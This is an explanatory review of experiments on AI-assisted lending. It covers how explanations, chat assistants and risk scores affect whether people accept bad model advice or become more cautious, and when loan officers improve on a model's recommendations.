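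Even when a problem has a findable answer, people often can't correct the AI's mistakes if they can't find that answer themselves. On the visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 25% of the time when working alone and between 54% and 61% of the time with an AI. When the AI was wrong, they recovered from its mistake in 16% to 38% of cases, depending on what they saw besides its answer.

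Loan decisions involve both kinds of task. Nobody can look up whether the electrician will repay, but an officer can check whether the income on the form matches a tax return and whether the debts entered into the model are correct. A bank that wants its officers to catch mistakes should give them the original documents and time to read them, because officers who see only the model's inputs and score have little to check them against.

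## Do explanations and chat assistants help people reject bad advice?

Explanations have mostly not helped lay participants reject bad advice about loans. In the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, explanations made people accept more bad advice, and people who got them from a GPT-4 chat assistant did worst. Providing explanations is still a reasonable idea, because a loan officer who sees the model's reasons might notice a poor one that "refuse" and a score of 18% would not reveal.

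### Explaining one refusal

The most common explanation is feature importance, which shows how much each detail in the file raised or lowered the score. Suppose the average applicant's features add up to −2.2 in the bank's model, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The electrician's irregular income adds 0.6, a short credit history adds 0.4 and low debts subtract 0.3. The total is −1.5, which gives the score of 18%. Researchers often calculate these contributions with a method called SHAP, which also works for much more complicated models.

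A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would reverse the recommendation. If the electrician had a credit history of average length, the sum would be −1.9 and the score would be 13%, just under the bank's cut-off, so the screen might show "approved if the credit history were three years longer".

The bank could also show the officer similar past cases. In their 2025 experiment, Cau and Spano showed some participants the three past applications closest to the current one, with the AI's prediction for each. Showing whether those borrowers repaid, instead of the AI's predictions, would give the officer some evidence from outside the model.

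A rule might be "if the income is irregular and the credit history is under three years, refuse". Cau and Spano displayed each rule with its coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of all applicants who meet the rule's conditions. A rule with 95% precision matches the model's recommendation for 95% of those applicants. Neither figure measures how many of them would repay, though a hurried reader could easily think so.

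None of these explanations includes the electrician's maintenance contract, because the model has no data on it. They could still help an officer who knows about the contract. If irregular income is at the top of the list, the officer may realise that the contract makes it less of a concern. Lay participants don't have this kind of knowledge about the applicant.

### Dashboards, buttons and GPT-4

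He and colleagues compared five groups, totaling 306 people, on the study's ten loan applications. The advice was right on seven of them. A control group saw only the recommendation. Another group also had a dashboard with five explanation tools: feature importance, counterfactuals, a decision tree, a chart of how one feature affects the model's predictions in general, and a form for changing the application and seeing the new prediction.

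Everyone else used the same tools through one of three chat assistants. The simplest offered ready-made questions as buttons. The second also directed people back to the three features they had said mattered most in their first decision. The third let participants type whatever they liked, and GPT-4 chose a tool and put the result into words.

| Explanation | People | Agreement fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Average minutes |
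|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| dashboard | 61 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
| chat with buttons | 62 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| chat about the person's own reasons | 61 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
| chat with GPT-4 | 61 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more. They also made people much less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. This measure, called relative self-reliance, fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.11 with GPT-4. People with explanations also accepted more of the AI's corrections, but only the increase with the button chat was clearly larger than chance would explain. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and no group reached the 70% accuracy that people would have achieved by always following the AI.

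Accuracy hardly changed because people followed more of both the right and the wrong recommendations. The averages imply that participants without explanations followed about 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and 2.1 of the three wrong ones, while those with the GPT-4 chat assistant followed about 6.1 and 2.8. With the assistant, participants therefore made about 0.8 more correct decisions when the recommendation was right and 0.7 fewer when it was wrong.

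### How solid is the result?

Each participant's relative self-reliance is calculated from at most three loans, but the drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is still far too large to come from chance differences in who took part.

The small number of loans is a bigger problem than the number of people. Everyone saw the same three mistakes, and the loan model's confidence was high for two of them. If the explanations for those three happened to look convincing, three other mistakes might have given a different result. The experiment shows that explanations can make people give up right answers, but not how often this would happen across a bank's applications.

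It is also less clear that GPT-4 was worse than a simpler assistant. The GPT-4 group did detectably worse than the control and dashboard groups, but not detectably worse than the two groups with buttons. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group afterwards, outside their preregistered plan, so they didn't randomly assign people to it alongside the other groups.

Tiredness may also have led some participants to accept recommendations just to finish. The GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on a task that He and colleagues had expected to take 30, and the £4 payment for the session came to less than £4 an hour before bonuses.

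The chat records suggest another possibility. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group sent 1,946 messages, about three per loan, and some asked the assistant whether the applicant was creditworthy. If GPT-4 answered by repeating the loan model's prediction, those participants may have mistaken its answer for a second, independent assessment.

### Did people only think they understood?

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002 as people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. You may feel sure you know how a zip works until you try to explain it step by step. Similarly, a participant who has clicked through five tools may feel that they have checked the AI's advice when they have only read about it.

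Some of the results fit this account. Participants who said the explanations had improved their understanding were less likely to stick with a correct first answer when the advice was wrong (a correlation of −0.29). He and colleagues also tested actual understanding by comparing the three features each participant named with the features that most affected the model's output. The GPT-4 group did worst on this test, although it had spent the most time on explanations.

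Actually understanding the model didn't protect people from bad advice either. Participants who scored higher on the test were more accurate overall because they followed the AI more, but they were also less likely to keep a first answer that was right (a correlation of −0.30). If false understanding were the main problem, real understanding should have helped. Perhaps learning what a model looks at teaches people to judge applications the way it does, including the ones it gets wrong.

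The trust ratings don't fit the account well either. The GPT-4 group reported slightly less trust in the AI than the other groups with explanations, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants also gave all these ratings after making their decisions, so the decisions may have influenced the ratings. Researchers could test the account directly by asking participants to explain the model's reasoning and then rate their understanding again.

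The illusion of understanding may still be real. Cau and Spano cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues which suggests that people overestimate how well they understand feature importance. This illusion is one of several plausible causes of the overreliance in He and colleagues' experiment.

### Showing the expected profit

A loan officer might find a predicted profit or loss more useful than a list of features. For the electrician, the screen could show an expected loss of 260 dollars if the bank lends and zero if it refuses. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot test of this idea, in which 121 lay participants decided on 12 loans from Lending Club with advice that was right on eight. One group saw only the recommendation, one also saw the predicted profit or loss of each option,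 and one saw feature importance.

Participants followed 62% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 63% with feature importance and 71% with predicted profits. The pilot was small, so a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was between 65% and 67% in all three groups.

The extra agreement came mainly from loans on which the AI predicted a loss. People followed 81% of the AI's recommendations on these loans when they saw the predicted loss, compared with 71% without an explanation and 68% with feature importance. This difference could also be chance (p = 0.08), but Jakubik and colleagues had expected it because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the effect holds for loan officers, showing them predicted losses could make them refuse even more people who would have repaid.

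The size of the predicted loss matters, though. A loss of 260 dollars on a 10,000-dollar loan is close to breaking even, so an officer who knows about the maintenance contract has good reason to override the advice, but would need a much stronger reason if the predicted loss were 4,000 dollars. Jakubik and colleagues compared predicted gains with predicted losses, and that comparison doesn't show whether people took the size into account.

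### Four kinds of explanation side by side

Cau and Spano compared six groups. One had no AI. The other five saw the AI's recommendation, confidence and overall accuracy from the start, and four of these also saw one kind of explanation each: feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases or rules.

Cau and Spano detected no difference in accuracy between the groups with AI advice, though they had expected feature importance to lead to the most accurate decisions.

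A follow-up analysis provides the best evidence from these loan studies that an explanation can help people reject bad advice. On the usual reading of its figures, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. They may help by showing when the advice was a close call. For example, if a slightly smaller loan would have changed "refuse" to "approve", there is less reason to follow the refusal.

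This evidence is weak, however, because the analysis wasn't planned in advance, the AI was wrong on only three loans, and each group had about 48 people. Cau and Spano also interpret the result differently, as a sign that counterfactuals help overall but can sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance, but that isn't necessarily a drawback. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which the explanations people found easy to understand were also more misleading.

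In Cau and Spano's loan study, participants who enjoyed hard thinking more were no more accurate than the others and found the task about as hard, though they might be expected to get more out of explanations. Cau and Spano measured this trait, called "need for cognition", with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and compared the higher-scoring half of participants with the rest. They suggest that the loan task may be so complex that the trait stops mattering, or that the trait doesn't predict how people use AI.

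High and low scorers also agreed on what had mattered most to them. They ranked the loan details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Yet the AI's confidence strongly affected how often people followed it, so their own accounts of what influenced them may not be reliable. (On the loans where the AI was highly confident, they did move its information up to second place.)

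Participants also rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. They found decisions about 0.4 points easier when the AI was highly confident, whether or not it was right. When the AI wrongly recommended approving one loan with high confidence, 85% of people followed it, and they rated the decision's difficulty 3.3 on average, almost as easy as decisions where the AI was confident and right. For a loan that the AI correctly recommended refusing, 56% rejected the recommendation, apparently because the AI's confidence was low.

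### Why the loan studies differ

People followed most of the bad advice in all three experiments, and no explanation clearly made their decisions more accurate. This fits Green and Chen's earlier finding that explanations didn't detectably improve people's estimates of default risk.

| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | none | 76% | 70% |
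| | dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| | chat with GPT-4 | 87% | 93% |
| Jakubik and colleagues | none | 80% | 62% |
| | feature importance | 82% | 63% |
| | predicted profit | 84% | 71% |
| Cau and Spano | all groups with AI | 69% | 77% |

Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations make people follow the AI more. Explanations clearly had this effect in the study by He and colleagues, but showing feature importance made almost no difference in the pilot.

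The amount of explanation may be one reason. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could explore five explanation tools, and those with a chat assistant had to open at least two different explanations before moving on. Participants in the pilot saw only one chart, which showed which features mattered to the model in general. The chart was the same for every loan, so it couldn't help them tell good advice from bad, and they could ignore it after the first loan.

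The table also shows that people in the pilot were much better at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, they followed right advice 18 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 6 points in He and colleagues' control group. Cau and Spano's participants followed wrong advice more often than right.

Differences in how the experiments defined the correct decision probably explain part of this. In the pilot, the correct decision was the one with the better estimated return. It didn't depend on whether a single borrower happened to repay, so a careful reader of the file could in principle spot the AI's mistakes. In the other two experiments, which used the Kaggle data, the correct decision was whatever Dream Housing Finance decided. The AI made confident mistakes there when the company departed from its usual pattern, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the file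 and that no explanation of the model could reveal.

### Would a newer assistant do better?

Lenders can now use much stronger models than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and these would probably describe the loan model's reasons more accurately. But when a prediction is wrong, an accurate description of the reasons behind it still gives people reasons to accept it. To warn people, the assistant would have to judge some loans better than the loan model does. GPT-5 would have struggled to do this, because in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) it was worse at predicting mortgage approvals than XGBoost, the type of model that gave the advice in He and colleagues' experiment.

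The same paper presents a language model specially trained to explain mortgage decisions. Expert underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of a version without that training and found them clearer and more trustworthy. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used a small loan-approval game, people's reported trust also varied with the form of the explanation and whether they could interact with it. Such ratings aren't enough to judge explanations by, because participants in He and colleagues' study who found the explanations more useful were also more likely to give up right answers.

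A language model may also invent reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether language models can explain credit-risk models. When the researchers didn't supply a ranking of the features that mattered, the language models' own rankings generally matched the credit model poorly. A loan officer who pastes an application into a chatbot and asks why the bank's model refused it may therefore get a fluent answer that has little to do with the real reason.

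Even neutrally worded explanations can increase overreliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 predictions with GPT-4o's help. Half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income, which is a little like judging a loan application, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

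The neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, while the extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect. No style detectably changed accuracy, and much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, even though participants learned the right answer after every decision. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models but haven't tested them on people. They don't expect very different results because the explanations were similar.

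Written reasons had a less certain effect on pension savers. In the Korean experiment by Choi and colleagues, some participants read a short paragraph on how the AI's portfolio balanced returns against stability. About 41% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over into their choices, compared with 32% among people who saw only the numbers. The gap could be due to chance, but a fairly large effect is also possible.

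A full conversation with a recent model doesn't always change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither conversation changed how much they gave. But how much to give is a matter of preference, and people may be much less sure of themselves when they judge a stranger's loan.

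Explanations can help a lot when readers can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%, but they still accepted more than half of its mistakes. Readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but they can't check whether "irregular income" is a good reason for refusing the electrician without knowing more about the electrician's income.

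## Does seeing a risk score make people less willing to lend?

Seeing a risk score may make people less willing to lend, at least when lay people decide on government loans. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, people who saw a risk score estimated a much lower chance of default than people who didn't, but they refused about as many applicants. Green and Chen reasonably conclude that the score made people more cautious, but their design allows another explanation.

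### A prediction isn't a decision

A risk score only predicts default. The lender still has to decide how much risk is worth taking, which depends on the good the loan does. For a commercial lender that good is mostly profit, so the electrician's bank could calculate its 14% cut-off from two sums of money. A government programme that helps people on low incomes repair their homes has no such formula, and it may sensibly lend to someone a bank would refuse.

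Suppose two officials, Carla and Dev, are reviewing a loan application from a homeowner who wants to replace a leaking roof. Both normally accept a risk of up to 35%. Both first guess that this applicant's risk is 40%, then lower their estimates to 25% after seeing a risk score of 20%.

| | Estimate without score | Highest risk accepted | Decision | Estimate with score | Highest risk accepted | Decision |
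|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40% | 35% | refuse | 25% | 35% | approve |
| Dev | 40% | 35% | refuse | 25% | 20% | refuse |

If the score is accurate, it has improved both predictions. But it has also made Dev worry more about default, and Dev now accepts a risk of at most 20%. These two effects cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at Dev's decisions would think the score had no effect.

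Green and Chen say that supporters of risk scores in government expect officials to behave like Carla. If officials behave like Dev, a new score changes lending policy without anyone deciding to change it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can assess fairness without separating the prediction from the decision.

### Some people predict, others decide

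Of the 2,140 lay participants, 1,100 judged home-improvement loans and the rest judged whether to detain defendants before trial. The loan applicants came from a set of 300 Lending Club borrowers, 15.3% of whom had defaulted. A tutorial explained that these decisions should take into account other factors as well as risk.

Green and Chen randomly chose which participants saw the model's score, a percentage in steps of ten with no recommendation. They also randomly assigned about a quarter of the participants to estimate each applicant's risk and the rest to approve or refuse the loan.

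Green and Chen had some people estimate risk and others make the lending decisions, because being asked to estimate risk makes people think about it, which is the effect they wanted to detect. For each applicant, they averaged the estimates of about 18 people who saw the score and, separately, about 18 who didn't. They treated each average as the risk that the deciders in the same condition perceived.

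| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy of estimates (reverse Brier score, from 0 for worst to 1 for best) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Applications refused | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched the outcome | 72.2% | 70.5% |

The estimates became lower and more accurate, but refusals didn't fall. (The one-point rise could be chance.)

### How the regression separates the two effects

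Green and Chen fitted a logistic regression, the kind of formula the electrician's bank uses for its scores, to predict whether a participant would refuse an application:

*s* = −4.15 + 0.60 × risk + 0.74 × shown + 0.05 × risk × shown

Here "risk" is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else. As before, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns *s* into a probability. The full model also accounts for differences in how strict participants are and how appealing applicants are.

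The 0.60 means ten more points of perceived risk multiply the odds of refusal by about 1.8. If the score only improved people's estimates, as with Carla, applicants with the same perceived risk would be equally likely to be refused whether or not the score was shown, and the last two numbers would be zero. A positive number for "shown" means people refuse more at every level of perceived risk when they see the score. A positive number for the last term, the interaction, means they also react more strongly to differences in perceived risk.

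In the loan decisions, seeing the score multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.1, while the interaction was too small to distinguish from zero. The fitted chances for a typical participant show the pattern, with the pretrial results alongside:

| Perceived risk | Refuses loan, no score | Refuses loan, with score | Detains defendant, no score | Detains defendant, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
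| 10% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 9% | 19% | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | 24% | 46% | 56% | 61% |
| 70% | 51% | 75% | 81% | 90% |

The loan formula gives a result similar to Dev's case. Without a score, a typical participant has a 14% chance of refusing an applicant with the average perceived risk of 38.5%. If the score's only effect had been to lower that risk to 24.3%, the chance would have dropped to 6%, but the extra caution brings it back to 14%.

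Green and Chen simulated decisions on 4,231 other applicants to estimate how the score would affect a lending programme. Without a score, participants would refuse 222 of every 1,000 applicants. They would refuse 149 if the score changed only their estimates of risk, and 232 if it also made them more cautious. The paper's headline result, that the score "reduced government aid by 8.3%", is the gap between the last two figures in percentage points, so it compares the programme with a hypothetical case that nobody observed. Compared with having no score, the programme would make only ten fewer loans per 1,000 applicants.

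Participants didn't seem to notice any change. Afterwards, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. When they divided 100 points among the aims of a government lender, they gave 39 to the likelihood of repayment, compared with 41 from people who hadn't seen one. That difference could be due to chance.

### Bail decisions changed differently

In the pretrial decisions, seeing the score made people more sensitive to risk, but not more cautious at every risk level. A 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.4 with the score, compared with 1.8 without it. People who saw the score detained fewer defendants whose perceived risk was below roughly 42% and more of those above it. Overall, the detention rate was 42.1% with the score and 44.5% without it.

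Green and Chen don't know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they decide on bail, so the score strengthened an existing habit, whereas in the loan decisions it introduced a new worry. Another difference is that the pretrial score lowered the average estimate of risk only slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%.

### Did people really become more cautious?

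The biggest doubt about the loan result is that the perceived risks came from people other than those who made the lending decisions. People who saw no score estimated risks averaging two and a half times the real default rate. People without advice also estimated poorly in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, doing barely better than if they had answered 50% every time. Perhaps the score mainly taught people what a normal risk percentage is.

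The deciders never had to give a percentage. They may have believed all along that most applicants would repay, and refused about a fifth of them with or without a score. The regression would still show a large increase in caution, because it compares an unchanged refusal rate with much lower estimates. This would also explain why refusals didn't rise at every level of risk in the pretrial setting, where the estimates hardly changed.

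Green and Chen reject a similar explanation, that the score influenced the people making estimates more than the deciders. They point out that the score lowered perceived risk for 92% of loan applicants, yet almost half of those applicants were refused more often. For the explanation to hold, they argue, the score would have had to make the estimators see these applicants as less risky and the deciders see them as more risky. But only about 41 deciders in each condition judged any one applicant, so chance alone would raise the refusal rate for about half the applicants even if the score had no effect on refusals.

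The deciders took some account of the score, because refusals tended to fall for the applicants whose perceived risk fell most, relative to refusals for the others. But they could have used the score to compare applicants without changing their view of how common default is.

Green and Chen answer some other objections better. One is that the score only made people surer of their estimates. If so, they should have refused fewer applicants who seemed very safe, but they refused more. People who saw the score also didn't report more confidence. Another objection is that the score lowered people's opinion of how much good the loans do. Green and Chen think a large change like this is unlikely, and that it would shift lending policy in much the same way.

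A follow-up could have people make all their decisions before estimating the same applicants' risk. That way, the study wouldn't prompt them to think about risk before deciding, though they might partly use the estimates to justify their decisions. Even a person's own estimates may not explain their decisions well. In a pretrial experiment that Guo and colleagues discuss, no fixed rule linked participants' probability estimates to their yes-or-no decisions.

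### Flat pay and the right amount of caution

Only the people making estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy. Deciders received a flat fee whether or not they saw a score, so the fee alone can't explain a difference between those two groups. But the difference in pay could make the estimating and deciding tasks harder to compare. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) reports experiments with commercial bank loan officers in which pay schemes distorted even experienced officers' assessments of credit risk. The people paid for accuracy may therefore have judged the risk of the same loan differently than the deciders did.

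People who are paid a flat rate also can't tell from their pay what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best ones. They examined 39 studies that had called people's AI-assisted decisions flawed. Fourteen paid everyone a flat rate, and only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. By this standard, an experiment like Green and Chen's can show that a score changed people's decisions, but not that it made them worse.

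Whether the decisions got worse depends on what the lender values. In the simulation, the extra caution led to 83 more refusals per 1,000 applicants. The reported error rates suggest that about 66 of these people would have repaid and 17 would have defaulted. Using the bank's figures from the electrician example, avoiding 17 defaults would save 102,000 dollars and losing 66 good customers would lose 66,000, so the extra caution would be profitable. A government might reasonably prefer to make the 83 loans so that the homes get repaired.

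Green and Chen call the shift harmful because it would reduce aid to people on low incomes. That objection depends on a judgment about the right balance between risk and aid. Their other objection, which doesn't depend on that judgment, is that if a score changes how officials weigh risk, it changes public policy without democratic debate, and probably without the officials noticing.

### Loss aversion, blame and framing

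A risk score presents a loan in terms of its chance of default, which may lead lenders to give more weight to the possible loss. If the electrician's loan officer weighed the bank's 6,000-dollar loss from a default as if it were 12,000 dollars, the officer's personal cut-off would fall from 14% to 1,000/(1,000 + 12,000), or about 8%. Baidoo and Natarajan (2021), in *Profit-based credit models with lender's attitude towards risk and loss*, develop cut-offs that vary in this way with a lender's aversion to risk and loss.

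Fear of blame could have the same effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers more from a mistake if it goes against the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose that, for the officer, approving a loan against advice and seeing it default is equivalent to losing another 5,000 dollars. The cut-off for applicants with a "refuse" recommendation then falls to 1,000/12,000, again about 8%. The officer refuses the electrician even after hearing about the maintenance contract and putting the risk at 10%.

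McLaughlin and Spiess think people may also treat a bare score as an implied recommendation. But in their model, a recommendation to approve can make people more willing to lend, because rejecting an applicant against that advice also brings extra blame. This explanation fits the pretrial results better than the loan results, since people became more lenient towards low-risk defendants but stricter with all loan applicants.

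Green and Chen support their interpretation with studies of framing and priming among finance professionals. In the best known, *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014), financial professionals at a trade fair saw a made-up chart of either a booming or a crashing stock market and were asked how they would invest in that situation. They then divided 200 Swiss francs between a safe account and a risky asset with a positive expected return. Those who had seen the crash put 45% into the risky asset, compared with 58% for those who had seen the boom, although both groups faced the same odds and knew them.

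*Priming the Risk Attitudes of Professionals in Financial Decision Making* (Gilad and Kliger, 2008) also found that priming affected bank investment advisers and accountants more than it affected students. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Haigh and List in which professional traders showed more of one form of loss aversion than students did.

The priming results have not held up well in other groups. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four experiments with 1,939 people on Mechanical Turk, one of them closely modelled on the trade-fair study, and found no systematic effect on risk-taking. They write that the original result may have been a fluke or an overestimate, or that priming may work only on finance professionals. *Context moderates priming effects on financial risk taking* (2017) reported an experiment in which half of the 120 participants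 received a negative prime. Those participants were more cautious than the other half about gambles but not about products such as pensions.

Green and Chen also recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk, so it is doubtful that this kind of priming explains their loan result. But a risk score is a much stronger prompt than a chart seen beforehand, because it appears beside every application and is directly about the applicant. If only professionals respond to priming, loan officers could react more strongly than Green and Chen's participants did.

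Showing the chance of repayment instead of the chance of default might not remove the caution. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%, and so lends too cautiously to maximise the company's profit.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated Green and Chen's loan experiment with loan officers. In the nearest later study, Nizri and colleagues asked lay participants how likely they were to approve a loan, showed them the model's predicted chance of repayment, and let them revise their answer. The changes in their answers could show whether seeing a score makes people less willing to lend. But Nizri and colleagues analysed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions, and people can follow predictions more closely by becoming either stricter or more lenient.

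Experts may react less to scores than lay people do. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American college (n = 19,545). Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, and their decisions were much the same whether an applicant got the more or the less favourable score. This suggests that small differences between models won't change many expert decisions. But every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing one made the officers more cautious.

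The strongest evidence from real decisions is about recommendations. Kentucky judges already saw whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk when a 2011 law introduced a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The risk scores hadn't changed, so better predictions can't explain the increase.

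According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), Albright's interpretation is that judges could now share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. McKay notes that lenders are in a similar position, because their mistakes become visible only when they have been lenient. Green and Chen's participants saw a score with no recommendation, but if a bank put "approve" next to its low scores, its officers might become more willing to lend, because they could point to the recommendation if a borrower defaulted.

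## When do loan officers improve on the AI's recommendation?

Loan officers can improve on a good model's recommendations, mainly by overriding a few of them for a specific reason. They may have information the model lacks, or may notice that the reasons given for a recommendation don't support it. Officers who override often, or who gain personally from approving a loan, tend to cost the lender money. The evidence for this comes from working lenders, where bad decisions lose money.

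### Credit committees that expected a score

Risk scores didn't make the people deciding on loans at a Colombian bank noticeably less willing to lend, though they had that effect on lay participants in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at the bank, BancaMia, which makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. Most applicants have no audited accounts, so a loan officer visits them to collect financial figures. To estimate a restaurant's sales, for example, the officer may count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal.

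The officer then takes the file to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve the loan, change its size or length, or reject it. If the members can't decide, they send the officer out for more information or pass the file to a regional manager, whose time is expensive. The members' bonuses depend on the branch's loans, whoever approved them, so sending a difficult file to the regional manager doesn't reduce their bonuses.

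The bank had commissioned a risk score that used only information the officers already collected. A research assistant sat in on the committees in eight branches for four months and randomly assigned each application to one of three conditions as the discussion began.

| Condition | Applications | Committee reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 335 | 89% |
| Score shown at the start | 563 | 93% |
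| Provisional decision, then the score, then a final decision | 523 | 95% |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that scores reduced the number of undecided cases by about 40%. Committees spent 4.7 minutes on each file without a score and around 45 seconds longer with one.

Much of this change seems to have happened before anyone saw a score. In the third condition, committees knew they would see a score after making a provisional decision. That expectation accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase in decisions, though the estimate is imprecise. Committees almost never changed their minds after seeing the score. Perhaps members prepared better because colleagues could now compare their judgment with the score, or perhaps they felt safer deciding because they could use the score to justify a loan that later went bad. The trial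 can't separate these explanations.

Committees rejected about 1.2% of the applications they decided when they had a score, compared with 0.3% when they didn't. But the bank as a whole issued about as many loans, of about the same size, so regional managers would probably have rejected the extra applications anyway. The committees had considered default long before they had scores, which may be why the scores didn't make them more cautious.

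Defaults didn't differ detectably between the three conditions. But by the third month, committees were reaching decisions just as often without a score, probably because they had learned to guess it. So Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones outside the trial. In that comparison, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points in the trial branches, and the bank collected about 1.5 cents more per dollar lent. For scale, 9.5% of the trial's loans without scores had defaulted after a year. Both results could be due to chance (p < 0.10), and they depend on only 16 branches.

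### Underwriters against a machine

An AI that decides alone can do better than experienced staff. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied an American car lender that randomly sent each application to a human underwriter or an automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

The experiment was enormous. In an earlier presentation of the results, Jansen and colleagues describe about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans. They put the profitability of the underwriters' loans at 26.4% and the machine's at 2.7 percentage points more. The machine charged interest rates that were 0.44 points higher on average, and its loans were 1.6 points less likely to default. (The profits are per loan. A lender that charges more may also win fewer loans, which would reduce its total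 profit.)

On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the machine performed about equally well. The underwriters did worse than the machine on riskier loans and on complex ones, which Jansen and colleagues define as loans whose outcome is hard to predict. The underwriters worked from guidelines that simplified the many risk factors, while the machine could combine them in more complicated ways.

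Underwriters also did worse where they had a reason to get around the lender's rules. Lenders compete for car loans by sending bids to the dealer. This lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's business could therefore make a more attractive bid just below 125%. In that range, the underwriters' loans went to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in that range was eight percentage points (38%) lower.

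The experiment suggests what a lender would lose if officers ignored a good model altogether. It doesn't show what happens when officers can override a model, because these underwriters had no AI advice.

Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment on trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. They recruited 428 lenders who relied heavily on a machine-generated risk model, and gave half of them more discretion to depart from its recommendations. Credit risk fell further in that half. The effect was especially strong for privately owned clients without social media accounts, about whom a machine would probably have less information.

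### Noticing that the reasons don't fit

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026) report in *The Power of Disagreement* that evaluators in a field experiment on loan applications made better decisions with an algorithm than the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether the algorithm's recommendation came with reasons. The benefit of working together varied between these four conditions.

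Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which an evaluator corrected the algorithm's mistake.

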